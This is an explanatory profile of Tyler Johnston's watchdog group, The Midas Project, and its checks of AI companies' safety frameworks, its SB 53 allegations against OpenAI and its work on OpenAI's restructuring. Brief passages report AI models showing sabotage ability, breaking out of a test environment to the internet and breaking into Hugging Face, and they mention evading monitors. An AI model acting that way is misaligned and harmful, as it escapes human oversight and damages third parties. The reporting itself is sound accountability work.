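# Tyler Johnston and The Midas Project: holding AI companies to their safety promises

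## Who is Tyler Johnston, and what is The Midas Project for?

Tyler Johnston is the founder and executive director of The Midas Project, a US nonprofit that checks whether AI companies keep the safety promises they publish, and campaigns when it believes they have not. He started the group in early 2024, after working in animal-welfare advocacy. Its publications include "The OpenAI Files", a 50-page report on how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has changed since its early days. In August 2025 OpenAI served the group with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, the company said it subpoenaed advocacy groups to look for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors.

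Most of these promises are in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its AI models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and for what it will do at each level of risk. Companies write these plans themselves, so their commitments range from substantial to minimal.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, pledging to publish such a framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The pledge appears in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the list of signatories later grew to twenty. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that ignores them risks little more than embarrassment.

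California has since gone further with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026. Its central rule is that large AI developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The requirement to follow it matters more to a watchdog, because a company that breaks its own safety commitments may now also be breaking the law. The Midas Project alleged such a violation in 2026.

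### From cage-free eggs to AI

Johnston has a bachelor's degree from Harvard College. Before 2024 he worked at The Humane League, which campaigns against the harshest practices in chicken farming, and at the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat. He then set up The Midas Project. In a funding appeal posted late in 2024 on Manifund, a site where projects ask for donations, he described himself as the group's only full-time employee. Since the summer it had run on less than $25,000 and volunteer help. He put its reserves at about $50,000 including pending grants, enough to last roughly a year. Its largest institutional grant, $31,000, came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks.

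He wanted another $119,000 to hire first a co-founder or programme director and then a campaigner, and after that to pay someone to improve the group's "all homemade" website. He thought a second full-time employee would help most, since he found running the group alone difficult, and even $30,000 would have covered one. A year later he was still the group's "founder and sole employee", according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025), a report for The Verge. Most of the people who take part in the group's campaigns are unpaid volunteers, according to The Midas Project's website in March 2026.

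Johnston wrote in the appeal that some institutional funders found the group's work too adversarial to support because of the reputational and legal risk, so small individual donations mattered more than usual. The Midas Project also states on its fundraising page that it does not accept direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, or gifts from their leaders. It reserves the right to refuse any other donation that might compromise its independence or appear to.

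The group disclosed less about itself in its first weeks. A reader of the launch announcement complained that the website did not say who ran the organisation, who funded it or even whether it was a nonprofit, so a competitor of the target company could be behind it. Johnston answered that he had posted under his own name, that US nonprofits must disclose their finances in annual filings, and that campaigning groups such as Greenpeace do not usually list their teams. He also wanted to protect contributors, since the work could make "some powerful enemies". Another reader pointed out that Greenpeace is old and famous, unlike a new group, and that anyone hostile could find the names within a minute anyway. That objection seems right, particularly because the group so often criticises AI companies for disclosing too little.

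### Why pressure, and why transparency

When he launched The Midas Project, Johnston argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, that AI risk is at least partly a market failure. He said competition pushes every company, even those that worry most about safety, to move fast and cut corners. Consumers, he argued, broadly think the risks are serious and would like the industry to slow down, but that opinion has no connection to the products they use every day. They also lack a Schelling point, an obvious option that people can all choose without arranging it beforehand, so their preference doesn't affect the market.

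Regulation is the usual remedy for a market failure, and Johnston called it the most promising solution for AI too. But he thought governments were moving too slowly, and that even a quick government would struggle to decide what to require, because the field was too young for anyone to know which safeguards would prove most useful. In the meantime companies would be governing themselves, and he wanted to make them compete to do it well, in what people in the field call a race to the top.

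The same uncertainty supports his emphasis on disclosure. In November 2025 he was the guest on *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* (2025), a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The institute's summary lists among the topics why transparency is crucial while technical solutions to AI safety remain elusive. Even if nobody can yet certify a model as safe, disclosure lets outsiders find out what a company tested, what it found and what it decided to do about it. The Midas Project says on its website that such information is meant for regulators, investors and the wider public, and complains that nearly all the important decisions about AI are now made in corporate boardrooms with little oversight.

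By February 2025 Johnston had become less hopeful about self-governance. The Seoul deadline had arrived, and he had graded the companies' frameworks in a public report card, the Seoul Tracker. In the forum post announcing it, he said that both compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped. He considered two arguments for voluntary frameworks. The first is that they encourage a race to the top, in which companies try to outdo each other on safety to win staff and public trust, but he saw little urgency or rigour. The second is that they serve as a laboratory, where companies try out practices and lawmakers later write the best ones into law. That requires companies to try different approaches, but he found that the frameworks varied mostly in how vague they could be "while claiming to manage risks".

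This finding was awkward for someone who had founded a group to encourage these policies. But it fits his view that regulation is the better answer, and he still hoped companies would feel more pressure to prove themselves as AI grew more capable. He hoped the report card might at least show outsiders that some frameworks deserve less trust than others.

He insists that none of this makes the group hostile to technology. Its website lists a pro-technology attitude among its central values, credits technical progress with penicillin, air conditioning and the internet, and says that progress in AI should continue. The group worries that advanced AI can do harm as well as good and that too few people have a say in how it develops. Its name reflects a similar concern, referring to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food and his family.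 Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, two prominent writers on AI risk, have used the myth to illustrate what happens when a powerful system pursues a badly specified goal.

Johnston is pro-technology, and he thinks the campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops probably went much further than was good for society. Yet when he launched The Midas Project, he was also a volunteer and board member at PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. He argued that AI is unprecedented and uniquely dangerous, so the comparison with nuclear power does not hold, though he added that people would have to judge that in hindsight.

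### How a corporate campaign works

The Midas Project's method comes from the campaigns to get hens out of battery cages. Most people already disapproved of the cages, so groups such as The Humane League and Mercy For Animals had to connect that disapproval with the eggs at a particular restaurant chain. Johnston says this led virtually all US food companies to commit to going cage-free.

Campaigners first choose a company, preferably one that lags behind its competitors and is small enough to feel the pressure. They make one specific demand that the company has the power to meet, and they end the campaign if it does. If private requests fail, they publicise the gap between what the company does and what its customers expect or its rivals already do. They then make it harder for the company to refuse, through petitions, calls and emails to people whose opinion it cares about. Each win makes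 the next threat more believable. Johnston noted that animal campaigners began by getting local restaurants to drop foie gras and worked their way up to McDonald's, although he thought AI campaigners had less time to build up in this way.

This is also his explanation of how a small group might sway a large company. The group only has to make refusing worse for the company than conceding, and it can seek out people who seldom hear from the public. In early 2025, for example, he urged readers to write to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI's corporate plans, partly because he could find almost no earlier case of grassroots letters to such offices. He expected the letters to influence the terms of the plans, but not to block them.

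One commenter on the launch post doubted that the approach used in egg campaigns would carry over to software. The commenter argued that food campaigns had moved companies that sell to consumers, whereas a coding tool is sold mainly to other businesses, and that AI companies probably fear losing staff or attracting regulation more than bad publicity. Johnston replied that animal groups had done best with a business-to-business sector, the catering firms that supply hospitals and universities. These firms have few customers, so losing even one contract hurts, and those customers answer to students and patients who care about animals. He added that Chicken Watch, which tracks welfare pledges, listed 586 from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors.

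The commenter conceded the point about business customers, and Johnston welcomed the advice about reaching employees. But all the evidence was still about food, where the requests are easy to understand. If a university asks its caterer for cage-free eggs, everyone knows what that means. Johnston said that nobody yet knew which AI safeguards were the most useful, and it is harder to organise customers around a standard that nobody can state as simply.

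### The Cognition campaign

On 13 June 2024 The Midas Project announced its first major campaign, against Cognition, a start-up less than a year old that had already reached a valuation of $2 billion. Its product, Devin, was a coding agent that could browse the web, write programs and run them without a person directing each step. Johnston argued that such a company should at least test for dangerous uses and unintended behaviour before release. As far as he could tell, Cognition had published no safety policy, and it had not answered the group's emails. The group demanded that it release a safety framework, meaning a policy based on risk evaluations, in line with industry practice.

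The group offered supporters five ways to help, in order of effort. They could follow its announcements, send in suggestions, spread the campaign on social media and sign the petition, donate, or volunteer. The group used an online "action hub" to assign small tasks, including emailing and phoning particular people connected to the company. By the end of the year the hub had around 60 users.

Several readers liked the idea, but one questioned the target. Cognition did not appear to train large models of its own; it built on other companies' models. If the gravest dangers come from the most powerful models, especially when used inside the companies that make them, then the campaign was aimed at the wrong kind of company. Johnston basically agreed. He had picked Cognition because he wanted to win, and larger opponents are harder to beat. Cognition made a high-risk product, was far behind on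 safety and was too small to ignore the group. This is a sensible way to build a reputation, but even a complete victory would have had a limited effect on the risks that worried him most.

The campaign only partly succeeded. Cognition released an acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may not do with a product, and Johnston counted this as a response to the campaign. But the campaign had asked what Cognition itself would test for before releasing a product, and late that year Johnston said it had not received an answer he considered strong enough.

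### Words without conduct

The Cognition result illustrates the main objection to this kind of work, which is that public pressure gets companies to publish policies, which they can do quickly, but changes their behaviour little. Some AI activists were already dismissing safety frameworks as "safety washing" when Johnston launched the group, and he acknowledged that even the cage-free pledges he took as his model of success might not all be fulfilled.

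In his 2024 appeal, Johnston acknowledged that the group had no strong history of success on its key goal of changing how AI companies govern themselves and evaluate risk. He also wrote that hostile campaigns might polarise employees at AI companies and put them off safety altogether. But he argued that a company can safely ignore its critics until their campaign is large enough to threaten its reputation, so a weak first year is little evidence of what a larger group could do. That may be true, but anyone running a campaign that has not yet worked could make the same argument.

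Johnston said he would consider winding the group down, or moving to neighbouring issues or strategies, if he saw no signs of clear impact "at a certain point". He also told a prospective donor that he might rather close it than run it at its 2024 size indefinitely. He gave no date or measure for either condition. When he ranked his own organisation first in a donation vote on the forum, he said that most of its value was speculative and that voting for himself felt "a bit icky".

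Johnston did not close The Midas Project, and in October 2025 its payroll was the same size as before, but its work had changed. In 2024 the group had already built a tool to detect changes in companies' safety policies and helped lead a petition accusing OpenAI of abandoning its original mission. On its website, the group now puts monitoring leading AI companies first, and promises that when a company backtracks, it will document the gap between the company's words and conduct and press for correction. It has also taken up the industry's political activity. It publishes a newsletter, *Model Republic*, on AI companies and the forces shaping AI policy, and Johnston spent much of a June 2026 interview, *The AI Lobby’s Dirty Tricks (Robert Wright & Tyler Johnston)* (Wright, 2026), on lobbying and the people who pay for it.

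## How does the group check AI companies' promises, and what has it found?

The Midas Project grades companies' safety frameworks against what the companies pledged, and logs later changes and apparent breaches. It works almost entirely from public documents, most of them written by the companies, so it can usually prove what a company wrote, but proving what the company did is harder. Its two allegations under SB 53 depend largely on how one reads a few sentences.

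### The Seoul Tracker

The Seoul signatories had promised to publish frameworks, to name levels of risk that would trigger particular safeguards, and to stick to the frameworks afterwards. The Midas Project says on its website that the tracker covers "five key components". The group also gives each company a letter grade. Johnston called the result "one opinionated take" on the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. He told readers not to take the grades too seriously.

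In its press release, The Midas Project (2025) announced that Anthropic had received the highest grade, a B-, and that six companies had received an F. Ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI, had not publicly met every part of the pledge. The ITU, a United Nations agency, repeated the tracker's count in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025): six companies had met the pledge, four had partly met it and six had fallen short.

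Some of the ten companies counted as "failures" had produced at least a draft. xAI had released one, and Meta had a framework, but Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", which leaves it free to decide that a precaution costs too much. Google also had a framework, but said its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

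The group said every company's risk thresholds were vague and incomplete, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. But it praised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, for addressing the dangers safety experts worry about most. These include biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act on their own, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.

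Johnston's grades look less harsh beside the scores in a study from outside his advocacy group. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks and also found that the commitments were often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them. A company that copied every leading practice already in use among its peers would score only 54%, three times the median.

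More companies have published frameworks since the deadline, bringing the total to twelve of the twenty signatories by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more recent, but it grades companies on six areas of safety, not just their frameworks. Anthropic still led, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth, xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh, and Mistral was last. Anthropic's grade was a C+, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and xAI and Mistral failed. The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

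### Watchtower

A company can rewrite a safety policy without telling anyone, so changes are easy to miss. The group's public dashboard, Watchtower, tracks changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and what the group considers violations.

In March 2025 the group reported that Anthropic had deleted from its website commitments it made in July 2023 at the Biden administration's request. The commitments included testing AI systems' security before release and investing in cybersecurity. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic now has a page called *Voluntary commitments*, which includes the Seoul commitments. The group's report was correct, but the deletion does not show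 that Anthropic stopped doing what it had promised.

xAI's case is more serious. When the company released its draft framework in February 2025, it set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. It missed that deadline, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from the group's findings. The fuller version came out in August. In it, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models knowingly make false statements.

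A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher reports this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the group's newsletter. She argues that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. That seems right, and a limit does little to constrain a company that can exempt a model after seeing its score.

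The case against Google relies more on inference. On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which would make Google's first answer wrong. The timing supports that inference but doesn't prove it.

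### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed clause

Disputes like these had no legal consequences until SB 53 took effect. The group made its first allegation under the law about five weeks later, in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first OpenAI model to be rated "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI had assigned the rating under its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which rates models by how much severe harm their capabilities could enable.

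OpenAI gave its reasons in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could do what the High level describes. But the model had passed the threshold on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company could not rule it out and chose to be cautious.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project said that a High rating for cybersecurity was enough to trigger these safeguards, and that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company considered the safeguards necessary only if the model also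 had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

OpenAI had already called the clause's wording "ambiguous" in the system card, and acknowledged that readers could take it to require safeguards for any internal use of a High model, "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities". It wrote that it had meant the safeguards are necessary when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" such autonomy, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

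That explanation supports the group's case more than OpenAI's, because OpenAI would not have needed to add the second condition in a note if the clause had plainly included it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which also campaigns for AI regulation, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Two other critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, agreed, according to Gallagher.

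Still, OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy. The danger it describes is a model that copies itself out of the company's systems or sabotages research there. Hacking skill would help a model do that, but it would probably also need to carry out a long plan without supervision. OpenAI may well have had both conditions in mind when it wrote the clause. But SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, and OpenAI explained what it meant only when it released the model. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them first. The group has the better case, judging by OpenAI's own description of the wording.

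Even on OpenAI's reading, the company has to be right that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the model had shown no such ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not rule out the ability, especially since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

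The evidence in the system card is mixed. It falls well short of proving that the model has long-range autonomy, but it is also a weak basis for ruling that out. OpenAI had the model plan and carry out whole attacks on simulated computer networks. It succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance across the scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from a US government centre also saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attacks from the security company Irregular, and it did slightly worse than its predecessor at diagnosing real problems from OpenAI's research.

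OpenAI applied a stricter standard to hacking than to autonomy when it assessed GPT-5.3-Codex. It treated the model as highly capable at hacking because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it, even though its tests for autonomy were worse. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely acted covertly but was much better at sabotage than any model Apollo had previously evaluated. Apollo cautioned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's argument about autonomy rests partly on that inability.

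OpenAI also could not easily claim to have met the requirement. It had been monitoring its own staff's use of such models for five months, but not in real time, and it acknowledged that this would not prevent harm well enough for a formal report on the risks of internal use. So if the group's reading is correct, OpenAI probably broke its framework.

### The missing risk tiers

The second allegation concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

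In September the group alleged that OpenAI had since broken SB 53 at least three times, by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards gave a risk tier in any of the four categories, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

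Whether a missing tier is a breach depends on what OpenAI promised. OpenAI made a qualified commitment to assign tiers. It wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It promised to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting, but did not explicitly promise to publish the tiers themselves. OpenAI had not defined numbered tiers for harmful manipulation, so the group cannot reasonably expect one there.

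In cybersecurity, the missing tier makes little difference. The second of the three tiers has nearly the same definition as High in the Preparedness Framework, so anyone who knows one rating can work out the other. The group has a much stronger case on loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and it promised to publish details of its assessments. But the group says the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, and Forlini reports that the system cards had no section on it.

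OpenAI has a partial defence, because it counts AI self-improvement as a form of loss of control and the Preparedness Framework covers self-improvement. It also called most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". But those tiers also cover other abilities, such as whether a model can evade the people and tools monitoring it, and a company can publish the results of exploratory tests. Unless OpenAI reported those results elsewhere, it seems to have left out something it promised to disclose. The omission was badly timed, because the company had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

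### California's response

The state has said little about either allegation. In February a representative of the attorney general's office told Nolan that the department was committed to enforcing California's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The three breaches the group alleged in September would cost OpenAI $3 million at most, which is trivial for a company of its size.

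California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). This allegation overlaps with the group's complaint about loss of control. But the state could prove that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate without showing that anything was missing from a system card, so the suit does not by itself support the group's reading of either framework.

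### Does checking promises reward vague ones?

Johnston told Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to" AI companies "to choose what the rules are". This makes the law easy to comply with, but it also means that companies face legal risk only if their promises are precise. A watchdog that looks for broken promises gives them another reason to be vague. xAI, for example, drew criticism for exceeding a numerical limit that it didn't have to set.

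Anthropic's recent policies suggest that the worry is justified. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a detailed safety framework, committed the company to pause if it could not meet certain safety thresholds. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to satisfy the law. The detailed policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. It promised regular risk reports and safety roadmaps instead, and blamed a collective action problem, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. OpenAI now also has two documents, the Preparedness Framework for its own approach and a more heavily qualified one for the law.

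Competition, as well as scrutiny from watchdogs, pushes companies to weaken their safety policies. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make commitments alone while its rivals were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A company under that pressure might well have weakened its policy even if nobody had been checking.

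The group's best answer to the objection is the Seoul Tracker, because a vague framework can get a bad grade even if nobody can show that the company broke it. But a bad grade causes a company only some embarrassment, whereas a broken promise can now lead to a fine. Companies therefore still have an incentive to be vague. Gallagher concedes this, writing that self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules". She argues that independent audits would not solve the problem on their own, since Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the thinner document.

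Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to set minimum standards. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is better for prescribing little, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to know what to require. Gallagher accepts that lawmakers should not write the technical rules. Her model is American accounting, where a federal regulator oversees an expert nonprofit that writes the standards, but no such body exists for AI.

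## What did it say about OpenAI's restructuring, and what came of it?

The Midas Project's best-known work concerns OpenAI's founding promise, which is much older than any safety framework. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In October 2025, OpenAI finished restructuring from a capped-profit company under the nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit holds a stake in the new company and still controls it. The Midas Project argued that the public stood to lose money and legal protection that OpenAI had promised it.

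### The old structure

OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations but needed far more to train its models, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by lawyers, AI experts and former OpenAI staff, described in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware how the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came before their returns. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The nonprofit would also govern any AGI OpenAI built, and Microsoft, a key investor, had no rights to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that this unusual structure kept the company focused on its mission.

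The structure also limited what investors could earn. The first investors could make at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. If an early investor put in $10 million and the stake eventually earned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

So the cap mattered only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, but that was the outcome it was meant for. It would also weaken over time, because The Economist reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025. After ten rises it would be about 620 times the investment, and the investor in the example could keep the whole $5 billion.

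### The plan of December 2024 and its partial reversal

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares would run the business. The nonprofit would own some of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science, but it would no longer be in charge. OpenAI was under pressure from investors. It had just raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

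On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave up the most contested part of the plan by letting the nonprofit keep control of the new company, but it still planned to remove the profit caps. Later that month OpenAI (2025) wrote to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to answer a petition from a coalition associated with the San Francisco Foundation. The coalition had accused OpenAI of failing to protect charitable assets. OpenAI said that many of the petition's legal arguments echoed those of its competitors and would fail under "a fair account of the facts".

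The Midas Project cannot take much credit for the reversal. Its best-known work on the restructuring, "The OpenAI Files" and an open letter, came afterwards. Before May it had urged people to write to the attorneys general, but so had others, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was suing the company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review in October 2024, before OpenAI published its plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Jennings's office had an interest in crediting itself, but its account is plausible because the two attorneys general, unlike the campaigners, could have gone to court to stop OpenAI.

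### The OpenAI Files

The Midas Project published *The OpenAI Files* on 18 June 2025 with the Tech Oversight Project, another nonprofit watchdog. Johnston had collected public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent the last month turning it into a report. It draws on more than 200 sources, including corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and a lot of journalism. The two groups sorted their concerns into four areas: the restructuring, the integrity of the chief executive, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. The quality of the evidence varies a lot across the four areas.

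It is strongest on the restructuring, because the groups could contrast OpenAI's own statements, which anyone can check. In 2019 the company wrote that it had designed its structure to put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it wrote that its new structure would require it to "balance" shareholders' interests with those of the public. The groups also argued that the May plan would leave the nonprofit without the authority to hold OpenAI to its mission. This was a prediction, since OpenAI had not yet settled the terms.

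The section on Altman's integrity relies mostly on testimony. According to an article in The Atlantic, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that she did not feel comfortable about Altman leading the company to AGI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, said that Altman should not have "the finger on the button". The groups also accuse Altman of repeatedly lying to board members. *The OpenAI Files*, Filonov's summary of the report, gives the example of a claim that lawyers had approved an exception to a safety process when they had not.

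These accounts deserve some weight because they come from people who worked closely with Altman, though several had fallen out with him. The board fired him in November 2023 and took him back within days. The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the events and concluded that the board had broad discretion to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot tell how WilmerHale weighed the accusations.

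The best evidence on transparency and safety is the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign, which a Vox journalist saw in 2024. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, likely worth millions of dollars. Altman said he had not known about this, but he had signed company papers that allowed it. His signature proves that he approved the papers, though he may not have read them closely. The complaints about rushed safety testing depend more on insiders' accounts. Some insiders went on the record, including Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work and wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

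The conflicts of interest are partly documented and partly guesswork. Several directors have business ties to OpenAI that are easy to establish. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, runs a company that resells OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, an OpenAI customer. We can only infer whether such ties ever changed a vote. Altman's investments are harder to establish. Field notes in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* that the groups gave their "best guess" at his portfolio. They listed companies with overlapping business with OpenAI, including the fusion developer Helion Energy, Reddit and Stripe. Some of those ties were only acquisition talks.

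The guess seems to have been broadly right. Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI, according to a 2026 court filing cited by the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. But large stakes do not show that he steered business towards those companies, and Taylor said in 2024 that Altman "consistently followed policies", as Quartz reported. The House Oversight Committee (2026) has not accused Altman of anything so far, but it has told him that it is investigating potential conflicts of interest, including whether investments of nonprofit money inflate the value of companies in which executives hold shares.

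The groups recommended that OpenAI keep the profit caps, guarantee that its mission comes first, and vet its leaders for integrity and conflicts of interest. They also called for a new investigation of Altman. They said they had received no funding or support from Musk, Anthropic, Google or any other competitor of OpenAI. That statement addresses the obvious suspicion that a rival paid for the report, but it does not identify the report's funders.

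OpenAI declined to comment to Field and did not respond to Nolan (2025) for *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. Both journalists noted that the press had already covered much of the material. That is fair, but it is only a mild criticism, because few people would have read the Vox article, the 2019 announcement and the directors' business profiles side by side, and the report made the contrast easy to see.

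Johnston's description of the report is less convincing. He told Field that it was "an archival project" that let readers draw their own conclusions. But the introduction calls the restructuring the "final unmasking" of a company that can no longer sustain its founding myth. The Tech Oversight Project's press release for the report, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), quotes the group's director saying that Altman "has repeatedly lied to board members". The report argues a case against OpenAI. It can still be accurate, but readers should expect to find OpenAI's defence elsewhere.

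### The open letter and the tax complaint

On 4 August 2025 The Midas Project published an open letter to OpenAI, organised jointly with Not For Private Gain's lead authors and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labour and nonprofit organisations. They asked the company seven questions about its plans. They argued that OpenAI's mission makes everyone a legal beneficiary of the nonprofit, yet OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*).

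More than 100 people and organisations signed at first, according to Encode (2025). They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Oliver Hart, the actor Stephen Fry, more than 50 professors and nine former OpenAI team members. The Midas Project later counted over 10,000 signatures.

The group also filed a complaint with the US Internal Revenue Service. According to TipRanks, it argued that Altman stood to profit from OpenAI's deals with companies he had invested in, and that this and the other directors' business ties broke the rules for tax-exempt nonprofits. Here the group went further than it had in the letter, accusing OpenAI of breaking the law instead of asking it for information. OpenAI had already denied violating its tax-exempt status when the San Francisco coalition accused it of doing so in the spring.

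### The October 2025 settlement

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. In return, it accepted about twenty conditions, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out. These conditions and OpenAI's corporate filings contain answers to most of the letter's questions, though often not the answers the signatories wanted. The comparison below also draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

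| Subject of the question | Position after October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Legal duty to put the mission first | Kept for safety and security decisions, where directors may consider nothing else. On other matters they may weigh shareholders' interests. |
| Power of the nonprofit | Reduced. It alone appoints the company's directors, it can remove them, and its safety committee can halt a release. It no longer manages the business. |
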